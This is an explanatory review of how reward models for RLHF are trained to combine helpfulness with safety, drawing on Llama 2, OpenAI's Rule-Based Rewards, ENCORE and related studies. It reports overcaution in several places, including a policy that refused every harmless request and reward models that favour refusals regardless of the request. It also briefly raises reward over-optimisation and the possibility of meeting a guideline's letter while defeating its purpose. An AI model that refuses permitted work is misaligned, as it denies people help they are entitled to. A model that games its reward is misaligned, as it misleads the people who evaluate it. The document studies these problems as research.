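# Value-shaped reward models: can safety be built into preference-based reinforcement learning without losing capability?

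## How does a reward model turn human preferences into training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a written rule or a list of correct answers. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can specify, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. Its central component is the reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Engineers fit this network to many human comparisons, then use its output in place of human judgement to train a second model, the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy tries out responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. In a chatbot, the policy is the chatbot itself, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

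*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using video games and simulated robots. The goal was to train behaviours, such as a backflip, for which nobody could easily write down a reward. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned to predict their answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Raters then compared new clips of the agent. About an hour of human time was enough to train the backflip and similar novel behaviours, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Needing so little feedback makes a reward model worthwhile, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could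 score by hand.

Over the next five years, researchers extended the method to text, first to summaries and then to general instructions. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) credits InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, with bringing RLHF to production scale. Also in 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic added human data on harmlessness, which they say InstructGPT's training lacked (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). ChatGPT then made RLHF famous, and it is now one of several training stages. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a sequence in which instruction tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format, preference training adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning improves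 performance on problems with checkable answers.

### One prompt, from comparison to policy

The instructions that Bai and colleagues wrote for their crowdworkers include a prompt from a user who has just got a dog, already owns a cat, and asks how to introduce them. One possible answer cites an invented statistic and recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal. Another advises a slow, controlled introduction, a safe space for each animal, and a vet or trainer if serious problems arise. If a crowdworker picks the second answer, the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one go into the dataset.

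The reward model is usually a language model that engineers have adapted to output a score. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule linking scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

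If the careful answer scores 2 and the careless one scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the careful answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31 when the crowdworker chose the careful answer and about 1.31 when they chose the other. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is largest where the network had the order wrong. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a difference in points predicts who will win. They also assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Bai and colleagues don't include this assumption in their formula.

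A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same choices as 2 and 1. The scores therefore have no natural zero and don't mark where responses become unacceptable. The lack of a threshold is harmless for questions about pets, but it can be a problem for questions about poison.

In the last stage, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. People no longer judge each response, so the trained policy depends heavily on how well the reward model generalizes from human choices to responses that no one compared. Bai and colleagues ran this stage on 137,000 prompts from their own data and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

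### Staying close to the starting point

A policy that chases the score alone may drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the reference model gives it. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

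*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(reward/β). If the reference model is equally likely to give either of the earlier answers about the dog and the cat, then with β at 1, the answer that scores 2 becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the answer that scores 1. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. With β at 10, the split is roughly 52 to 48, almost unchanged from the reference model.

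When β, the weight on the penalty for diverging from the reference model, is too small, the policy favours the highest-scoring responses, including those scored highly by mistake. Taken far enough, this becomes over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. When β is too large, the human comparisons barely affect the policy. No single value is right for every setting. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and because their divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point of reward. They suspected that they could have left it out. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the penalty as more important, because it sees the reference model as a store of prior knowledge and safe behaviour. On that view, the penalty protects both capability and safety, but only to the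 extent that the reference model already had them.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms account for most of the experiments on language models. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the policy's expected reward. PPO makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain by changing a response's probability. The critic adds substantially to memory use because it is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

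Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the group provides no reward signal. GRPO keeps clipping and the KL penalty. It became popular through its use in mathematics, but it also works with a learned reward. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses it with a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry loss above.

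Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges the exact solution, which gives the best policy for a given reward, to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward is then β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a formula that engineers can minimise directly on the human comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning, but the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which carefully tuned PPO did better. To make a model safer, engineers using PPO or GRPO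 can alter the score or add a second one, whereas in plain DPO the values enter almost entirely through the choice of comparisons.

PPO and GRPO maximise whatever numerical reward they are given. A verifiable reward comes from a check with a definite answer, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. A learned reward is a prediction of what raters would prefer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what the field turns to when no right answer exists. A verifiable reward can still be poor if the tests are incomplete, but anyone can inspect the check to see what it rewards. That is much harder with a network trained on thousands of opinions. No unit test can determine whether a reply to a distressed user does harm, so safety mostly depends on learned rewards. Some authors also call a reward "verifiable" when a model grades answers against written criteria, which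 blurs the distinction.

### The comparisons behind most experiments

Much of the research on safety rewards relies on two public datasets. One is HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), for which Bai and colleagues collected about 160,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or help with a text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and picked the *more harmful* response. Training reverses that choice, so the less harmful response counts as better.

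The paper reports about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The researchers chose not to define either term and relied on the crowdworkers' intuition. They later found that their own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also regretted asking crowdworkers to pick the worse response in the harmlessness comparisons, because the resulting data contain many examples of what to avoid but few of good replies to harmful requests.

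At Peking University, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected preferences in a more structured way for *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Their dataset has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts, most of them harmful by design, and small models of the open-weight Llama family wrote the answers. Annotators first labeled each pair using 19 categories of harm, from privacy violation to human trafficking, and three levels of severity. They then compared two answers to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. An answer was more helpful if it was more accurate and informative and followed the instructions better, with no deduction for harm. Annotators judged harmlessness by reading the question and answer together, so a safe reply to a dangerous question counts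 as safe.

Ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately produces some strange-looking results. When two models each explained how to break into a government database, annotators rated one explanation more helpful and the other less harmful, though both are labeled "unsafe". Crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 84% of the time, but this figure is hardly comparable with Anthropic's 63% because GPT-4 had suggested labels to the annotators before they decided.

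Both datasets are still in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a 10,000-sample version of PKU-SafeRLHF and an 8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. The datasets consist of conversations and single questions with answers, so results based on them provide little direct evidence about systems that work for hours with software tools.

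### What "value-shaped" means

According to Lambert, a single preference score has to compress helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the screen. Every reward model therefore reflects someone's values in a loose sense. In the narrower sense that matters for safety, a value-shaped reward model has scores that reflect value judgements such as harmlessness as well as the quality of the answer. A reward model trained only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons mainly measures quality, and adding the red-teaming comparisons makes it value-shaped. The term does not imply that the model holds values or that the values are widely shared. At one stage of Anthropic's project, for example, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data.

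Capability means how well a model performs tasks such as mathematics, programming or answering factual questions, and researchers usually measure it with benchmarks. Safety here means only that the model does not produce harmful content or help people do harm, even when they press it to. Over-refusal means refusing or evading harmless requests. A model that refused every request would pass most safety tests but be useless, so safety results mean little without a measure of over-refusal.

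Three questions follow: how safety gets into the reward, how much capability is lost by adding it (researchers call this loss the alignment tax), and whether the safety lasts through further training and long use.

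## How can safety be written into the reward score?

PPO and GRPO need one number for each response, so anyone who wants a model to be both helpful and safe has to merge the two aims into one score. Engineers can do this in the training data, in a formula that combines several scores, or in a written policy that the reward model reads along with the response. The balance between helpfulness and safety is much easier to inspect in some of these places than in others.

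### One scorer for both aims

The simplest design trains one reward model on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Bai and colleagues did this with the two halves of HH-RLHF. The model learns from the comparisons how much a harmful detail should lower the score of an otherwise good answer, so nobody has to choose a weight for safety.

Pooling the helpfulness and red-teaming data only slightly worsened the reward model's calibration. For a model trained only on helpfulness, the gap between two scores closely matched how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response. The mixed model was slightly under-confident, ranking pairs correctly a little more often than its score gaps implied. Bai and colleagues saw a bigger problem in their red-teaming data, where each conversation continued from the more harmful response. They believe this mismatch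 with the helpfulness data made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, apart from any interference between the two aims within the reward model.

The main weakness of a pooled scorer is that its balance between safety and helpfulness depends on the make-up of the dataset, where a mistake is easy to miss. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a mistake at OpenAI. The team added human safety comparisons to a helpfulness dataset, at about 1% of the total. They found the mistake only after a full run of reinforcement learning, when the first policy trained on this data refused every harmless request in their safety evaluation. Only a third of the training examples with harmless requests had included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model had seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result,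 it scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team fixed the data by adding a refusal as a bad answer for every harmless request.

### Why a fixed weight is hard to set

Training two scorers makes the balance explicit. The obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total = helpfulness + w × safety

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, includes some real scores that show the difficulty. Meta's two reward models, which score from 0 to 1, gave an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. They gave a refusal to explain how to cheat customers with cars that don't run 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Suppose that a refusal of the Ponzi question would get the same scores as the refusal about the cars. The winner then depends on w:

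| Safety weight w | Explanation of Ponzi schemes | Refusal | Higher total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.68 | Explanation |
| 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.15 | Explanation |
| 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.34 | Refusal |
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 2.10 | Refusal |

The order reverses at a weight of about 1.05. If the explanation is acceptable (an encyclopedia would print much the same text), the weight has to stay below that. The policy might also answer the question about the cars with a workable guide to the fraud, which scores 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety. The refusal beats this guide only if the weight is above about 0.92. Allowing the explanation and blocking the guide therefore requires a weight between 0.92 and 1.05. If the safety model errs slightly and gives the guide 0.25, the refusal needs a weight above 1.11, and no fixed weight gets both requests right.

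Real training involves thousands of prompts, each with its own crossing point. The scores also have no natural scale, so a weight that suits one pair of reward models may not suit the next pair. People also disagree about the target. Meta itself, for example, classed the Ponzi explanation as unsafe. Some researchers avoid choosing a weight by setting a limit on harm, which they measure with a separate cost model.

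### Llama 2's switching rule

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and didn't add their scores together. Its annotators compared responses for each quality under separate guidelines, because instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful while being plainly unsafe. In the safety task, they also marked whether each response was safe, and Meta discarded any example in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. *Llama 2* gives a practical reason for training two models. A single model would have to identify adversarial prompts as well as better responses, and the tension between helpfulness and safety might make that harder.

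For each response during reinforcement learning, the rule works as follows:

1. If Meta has tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe response, use the safety score.
2. If the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score whatever the prompt.
3. Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Meta then rescales the result and subtracts the usual KL penalty. Under this rule, the tag determines whether the Ponzi explanation or the refusal scores higher. Without a tag, both responses clear the 0.15 threshold, so the explanation scores 0.98 and the refusal 0.20. With a tag, the refusal scores 0.95 and the explanation 0.21.

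Switching between the safety and helpfulness scores removes the weight but leaves two problems. On tagged prompts, helpfulness counts for nothing, so a curt refusal and a careful explanation of the risks earn the same reward if their safety scores are equal. On untagged prompts, a small drop in safety can sharply cut the reward. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.98 earns 0.98 when its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 when its safety score is 0.14. The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones.

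Training separate reward models for safety and helpfulness also made less difference than the design might suggest. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model scored the annotators' preferred response higher 64.5% of the time, against 62.8% for the helpfulness model. These results may be close partly because Meta included some safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data. The gap was wider on pairs where annotators had rated one response significantly better (94.3% against 89.9%). On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model matched the annotators' choice 56.2% of the time, against 63.2% for the helpfulness model.

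Meta also tested the effect of adding safety data by fine-tuning six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 samples, and between 0% and 100% of roughly 100,000 safety samples. As safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta suggests that there were already enough helpfulness data to keep that score from falling. But Meta's own reward models scored the responses for both safety and helpfulness, and an average can hide narrow failures. Wrongful refusals also became more common with more safety data. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

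### Scoring against written rules

Comparisons record which response someone preferred but not why. When OpenAI had annotators rank replies to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Changing the policy afterwards would have meant relabelling or collecting new data. Engineers can state the reason directly in a written rule and edit the rule later.

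Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early and influential version. It starts with a model trained by RLHF only on human judgements of helpfulness. For harmlessness, a language model replaces the crowdworkers in comparing pairs of responses against a written principle, and its choices are used to train the reward model. This saves a great deal of human labour, but Mu and colleagues point out two weaknesses. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the AI. The principles also reach the policy only through a dataset of comparisons and a reward model trained on it, so details can get lost.

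OpenAI's alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, skips the dataset of comparisons and applies the rules during reinforcement learning. It starts from a given safety policy and sorts requests into three types. The model should flatly refuse some (such as requests for malware), gently decline others (such as requests for methods of self-harm), and comply with the rest. The method then builds the reward in four steps.

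First, the researchers break the policy into propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false of a response. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, criticises the user's request, or complies with at least part of the request. Language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

The rules then rank combinations of propositions for each type of request. When a request calls for a flat refusal, the ideal response apologises briefly and declines. A refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and any response with disallowed content ranks lowest.

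During training, another language model, the grader, reads each response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions by hand on 518 responses they had labelled themselves.

Finally, a linear formula turns these probabilities into a score and adds it to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total = helpfulness score + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

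There are about 20 features for each type of request, mostly the probabilities of individual propositions. To find the weights, the team generated four responses to each of several thousand prompts: one ideal, two flawed in style or substance, and one unacceptable. They then minimised this loss over pairs of responses:

loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better))

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 to a set of bomb-making instructions and 1 to a polite refusal. The rules then have to add at least 3 more points to the refusal than to the instructions to bring the loss to zero. Fitting the weights this way matches them to the scale of the reward model they are used with, and takes a few minutes on a laptop.

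Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplying them by 10. With fitted weights, a medium-sized policy avoided disallowed content in 94.5% of cases and answered 93.7% of harmless requests. The hand-set weights gave 96.2% and 90.3%, and the tenfold weights gave 98.6% and 87.7%. (The column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped, so these figures follow its text.) The weights affected refusal style even more. When a request called for a flat refusal, the policy gave one in the ideal form 76.7% of the time with fitted weights, 2.9% with hand-set weights and 67.5% with tenfold weights.

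For the main comparison, OpenAI trained three large policies. One used only helpfulness data, another added human safety comparisons (after the repair described earlier), and the third added the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which policy had produced them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages beside it.

| Safety training | Avoided disallowed content | Answered harmless requests | F1 |
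| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based policy has the best balance as measured by F1, but that score reflects a choice to treat needless refusals and harmful answers as equally bad. By that measure, a policy with no safety training beats the one trained on human safety comparisons. The test was also small, with 283 requests that deserved an answer and 70 that called for a flat refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the outside classifier Llama Guard 2 passed 85.7% of responses from the helpfulness-only policy, 95.2% from the rule-based policy and 98.8% from the policy trained on human comparisons. Someone worried mainly about harmful answers would therefore choose the policy trained on human comparisons. On four capability tests, the three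 policies' scores didn't differ by more than the noise.

The rules also improved reward models that had already learned to favour refusals. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety comparisons cut over-refusal by 16%. Adding them to one trained on outdated safety data cut over-refusal by 10% and made the policy safer.

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* emphasises that engineers can adapt the reward to a new policy by changing the rules, because the grader is a fixed language model. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says the method has been part of its safety training since the launch of GPT-4.

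The approach depends heavily on the grader. The largest one judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%. In training, larger graders mostly reduced over-refusal and left safety about the same. The approach also relies on an automatic labeller to decide what type of response each prompt calls for. Human labels agreed with it on 85% of the prompts it marked for compliance. Changing the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer during training still trades safety against over-refusal. The method also requires behaviour that people can specify. An apology is easy to detect, but there is no checklist for a good essay, so Mu and colleagues leave general quality to the ordinary reward model.

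### Weighting many rules by entropy

Once a score has many parts, someone has to decide how much each should count. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for a way to do this without fitting weights to human labels. They took ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping by race, gender or sexual orientation, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate responses against each. The responses came from about 70,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each rule, the researchers then computed the entropy of its ratings:

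H = −Σ p(rating) × log p(rating)

Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread. A rule that uses five ratings equally often has an entropy of about 1.61, while a rule that gives one rating 90% of the time and another 10% has an entropy of about 0.33. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the two combined.

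ENCORE makes each rule's weight proportional to e^(−H/2), so the concentrated rule in the example would count about 1.9 times as much as the evenly spread one. A reward model learns to predict all ten ratings, and the final score is their weighted sum. On the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher, ENCORE was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

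An ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer built on the same base model did much worse, at 66.6%. It almost always ranked a refusal first when the request was harmful, but when a request only sounded harmful, it ranked the helpful answer first 13.6% of the time. ENCORE did so in 72.4% of these cases, and GPT-4o, used as a judge with no special training, did so in 95.6%.

The correlations are striking, but each rests on only ten rules. In the theory behind them, Li and colleagues prove only that training would give almost no weight to a rule whose ratings fail to separate better responses from worse ones. An even spread of ratings doesn't necessarily mean that a rule fails in this way, since a careful rater might use the whole scale and still put responses in the right order. The formula also doesn't use human choices, so a rule that the rating model applies very consistently but wrongly would still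 receive a large weight. Nor does entropy measure how serious a harm is, so a rule against rudeness could outweigh a rule against helping with violence because its ratings are more concentrated.

Li and colleagues tested only the scorer and didn't train a policy with it. Evidence from outside safety suggests that policy training can give unexpected results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, averaged an ordinary reward model with one that scored several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. The combination helped when they trained a policy with PPO on unfamiliar prompts. It did worse than the ordinary reward model alone at picking the best of many responses, because the multi-attribute scorer was weak and made the combined score less accurate. Training both on a shared network fixed the problem in their experiments.

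### Making strictness an input

All of these designs fix what counts as unsafe before training, but a film studio and a language school may want different limits. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that takes the safety policy as input, written as a list of prohibited categories, along with the conversation and the response. The model predicts whether the next word should be "safe" or "unsafe", and the relative probability of the two words gives a graded score.

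To learn to follow the policy it is given, a model needs examples in which the same response is safe under one policy and unsafe under another. The team made these examples by taking real conversations from existing safety datasets and having language models vary only the policy.

The first changes which categories the policy contains. For each conversation, a reasoning model generates one new category that the response would violate and one that it would not. Adding the violated category can make a safe response unsafe, even if the category is unusual, so the reward model can't rely on a fixed definition of harm.

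The second changes how strict a category is. A language model divides a category such as violence into subcategories, sorts them by severity, and writes a series of guidelines that ban progressively more of them. The reward model then learns to score the same response as safer under the lenient guideline than under the strict one, by a margin. Because language models often write guidelines that don't do what was asked, the team checked every pair with a safety classifier. They kept a pair only if they were statistically confident that the stricter guideline caught more than 95% of what the lenient one caught. They then inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85 had the intended order.

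On one test of these strict and lenient pairs, the reward model picked the safer case 78.2% of the time, while three existing models scored between 60.5% and 65.1%. On another, it scored 64.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best existing model. Jiang and colleagues built both tests with the same procedure as their training data, so the results show that the model learned the intended ordering but are weak evidence of how it handles policies that people write from scratch. CoSApien, a separate benchmark of custom safety policies that they kept out of training, provides better evidence. The model's F1 for spotting violations on it was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best of the other models tested.

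To test whether this helps in training, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model under five of the CoSApien policies, using the product of the safety and helpfulness scores as the reward. With an online method similar to PPO, their configurable reward model gave the best combined result under all five policies. In each case, though, using an ordinary Llama model as the safety scorer produced a safer model. Under an Arab publisher's policy, the configurable reward model led to a safety score of 0.77 and a helpfulness score of 4.75, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 for the Llama scorer. The configurable reward model led to fewer needless refusals, and it ranks first because the combined measure, like the reward, multiplies safety by helpfulness.

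Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores implicitly sets a weight between them. With that weighting, the Ponzi explanation would score about 0.21 and the refusal about 0.19. Jiang and colleagues scaled the safety score up and down before combining it with helpfulness, and plotted the results as a Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between two goals. Their reward model gave better trade-offs than the alternatives across the whole range. They ran this test only for the Arab publisher's policy, so it is not yet known whether the advantage holds for other policies. They also didn't examine whether a trained model could learn to satisfy the letter of a safety guideline while defeating its purpose.

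Changing the written policy avoids retraining the reward model, but each of these chatbots still needed its own round of training. The reward model also retained some of its original definition of harm. Under a strict policy, it marked 84.3% of responses in the targeted category as unsafe. Deleting the category from the policy lowered that figure by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with a statement that such content was allowed lowered it by 70.8 points. A company that wants to lift a ban would therefore have to write the permission into the policy rather than just delete the rule.

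## What does a reward model learn when it is taught both helpfulness and harmlessness?

A reward model trained on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has to learn two aims that often favour different answers. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both and compared their choices. They then intervened on groups of neurons to find where in the network the two aims conflict.

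### The same models trained on one aim or both

Tanwar and Atanasova started with six small language models, three from the SmolLM2 family, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and three sizes of GPT-2. They trained each one as a helpful-only, a harmless-only and a mixed reward model, using the matching parts of HH-RLHF and the Bradley-Terry loss. With three random seeds for each, this made 54 reward models.

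They then tested the scorers on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks. In most of these tasks, the scorer has to rank the better of two answers higher, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows average accuracy on six of the tasks.

| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest, model should refuse | 11.51% | 98.67% | 86.08% |
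| XSTest, model should answer | 91.36% | 5.76% | 63.91% |
| Offensive requests, model should refuse | 18.67% | 99.00% | 87.00% |
| Dangerous requests, model should refuse | 0.22% | 95.78% | 41.56% |
| AlpacaEval (easy) | 87.39% | 17.83% | 88.44% |
| LLMBar (neighbour) | 23.47% | 74.25% | 21.35% |

XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reward models trained only on harmlessness averaged 98.67% accuracy on the requests that a model should refuse and 5.76% on those it should answer. They ranked the refusal first almost every time, whatever the request, so their high accuracy on unsafe requests is no evidence that they could distinguish these from harmless ones. Reward models trained only on helpfulness had the opposite bias.

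The mixed scorers could partly tell the two kinds of request apart, but their safety was inconsistent. They ranked the refusal first for 87% of offensive requests but only 42% of dangerous ones, which is worse than guessing. On ordinary helpfulness tasks, they behaved much like the helpful-only scorers. Across all 17 tasks, they averaged about 50%, compared with about 51% for the helpful-only scorers. This may be because HH-RLHF has far more comparisons for helpfulness than for harmlessness.

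### How much the mixed scorers retain

To measure what joint training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. They take all the test items that at least one of the two single-aim scorers gets right, and calculate the share that the mixed scorer also gets right:

retention = (items right for the mixed scorer and at least one single-aim scorer) / (items right for at least one single-aim scorer)

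Retention is the share of items that the mixed scorer gets right, out of those that at least one single-aim scorer gets right. It averaged 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks and 0.5670 on helpfulness tasks. Joint training therefore lost much of what the single-aim scorers could do, but it kept their simplest skills. Retention was highest, at 0.9578, on the hard version of AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary instruction-following, and it was 0.8723 for refusing offensive requests. The lowest retention was 0.2375, on one of the LLMBar tests.

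These averages look worse than they are, because retention is a demanding standard. The helpful-only and harmless-only scorers often make opposite choices, so on many tests at least one of them is right about nearly every item. No single scorer could match both, and one that chose at random would retain about half. Low retention can also mean that the mixed scorer behaved like one of the two. On the LLMBar test with the lowest retention, the harmless-only scorers were right 74% of the time, while the mixed and helpful-only scorers were both right less than a quarter of the time. Joint training reduced helpfulness almost not at all there, but the mixed scorers gained nothing from the harmlessness data.

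Even when reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of models trained on only one aim. This made good and bad answers harder to separate, a second loss that accuracy doesn't measure.

### An unexpected gain from harmlessness training

LLMBar's adversarial tests are meant to catch scorers misled by answers that look helpful but don't follow the instruction, for example because they answer a similar but different question. On the four adversarial versions, the harmless-only scorers chose the better answer 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for the helpful-only scorers. This is surprising because harmlessness data seem unlikely to help with such tests.

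Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a scorer more robust to superficially helpful answers. But the data could also fit a scorer that rates polished, eager answers lower whether or not they follow the instruction. Such a scorer would do well on LLMBar and fail on the easy and hard versions of AlpacaEval, where the better answer is usually the more polished one. On those versions, the harmless-only scorers chose the worse answer more than 80% of the time.

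The training data could easily teach such a dislike. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited 4,200 responses from HH-RLHF that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined or explained the problem with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative. The auditors labelled the responses themselves, and others might draw the lines differently, but the dataset is a poor guide to good refusals when so many of the preferred responses are useless.

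### Neurons that serve both aims

Accuracy alone can't explain why the mixed scorers fall short, so Tanwar and Atanasova examined the networks' neurons. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the network's layers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given text. For each scorer, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the kind of comparisons it had trained on. They then set those activations to zero, which is called ablation, and tested the scorer again.

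Ablating these neurons in reward models trained only for harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points on average and raised it slightly on helpfulness tasks. In reward models trained only for helpfulness, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that the neurons promote one aim and suppress the other.

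The first half of that claim is well supported, since ablating randomly chosen neurons did less damage, but the second half is weaker. On almost every test with two answers, ablation moved the single-aim scorers' accuracy towards 50%, whether from above or below. The harmless-only scorers' accuracy fell from 98.67% to about 71% on the XSTest requests that a model should refuse, and rose from 5.76% to about 33% on those it should answer. Any damage that makes a scorer's choices more random would raise its accuracy on tests where it had been systematically wrong, even if no neuron was suppressing anything.

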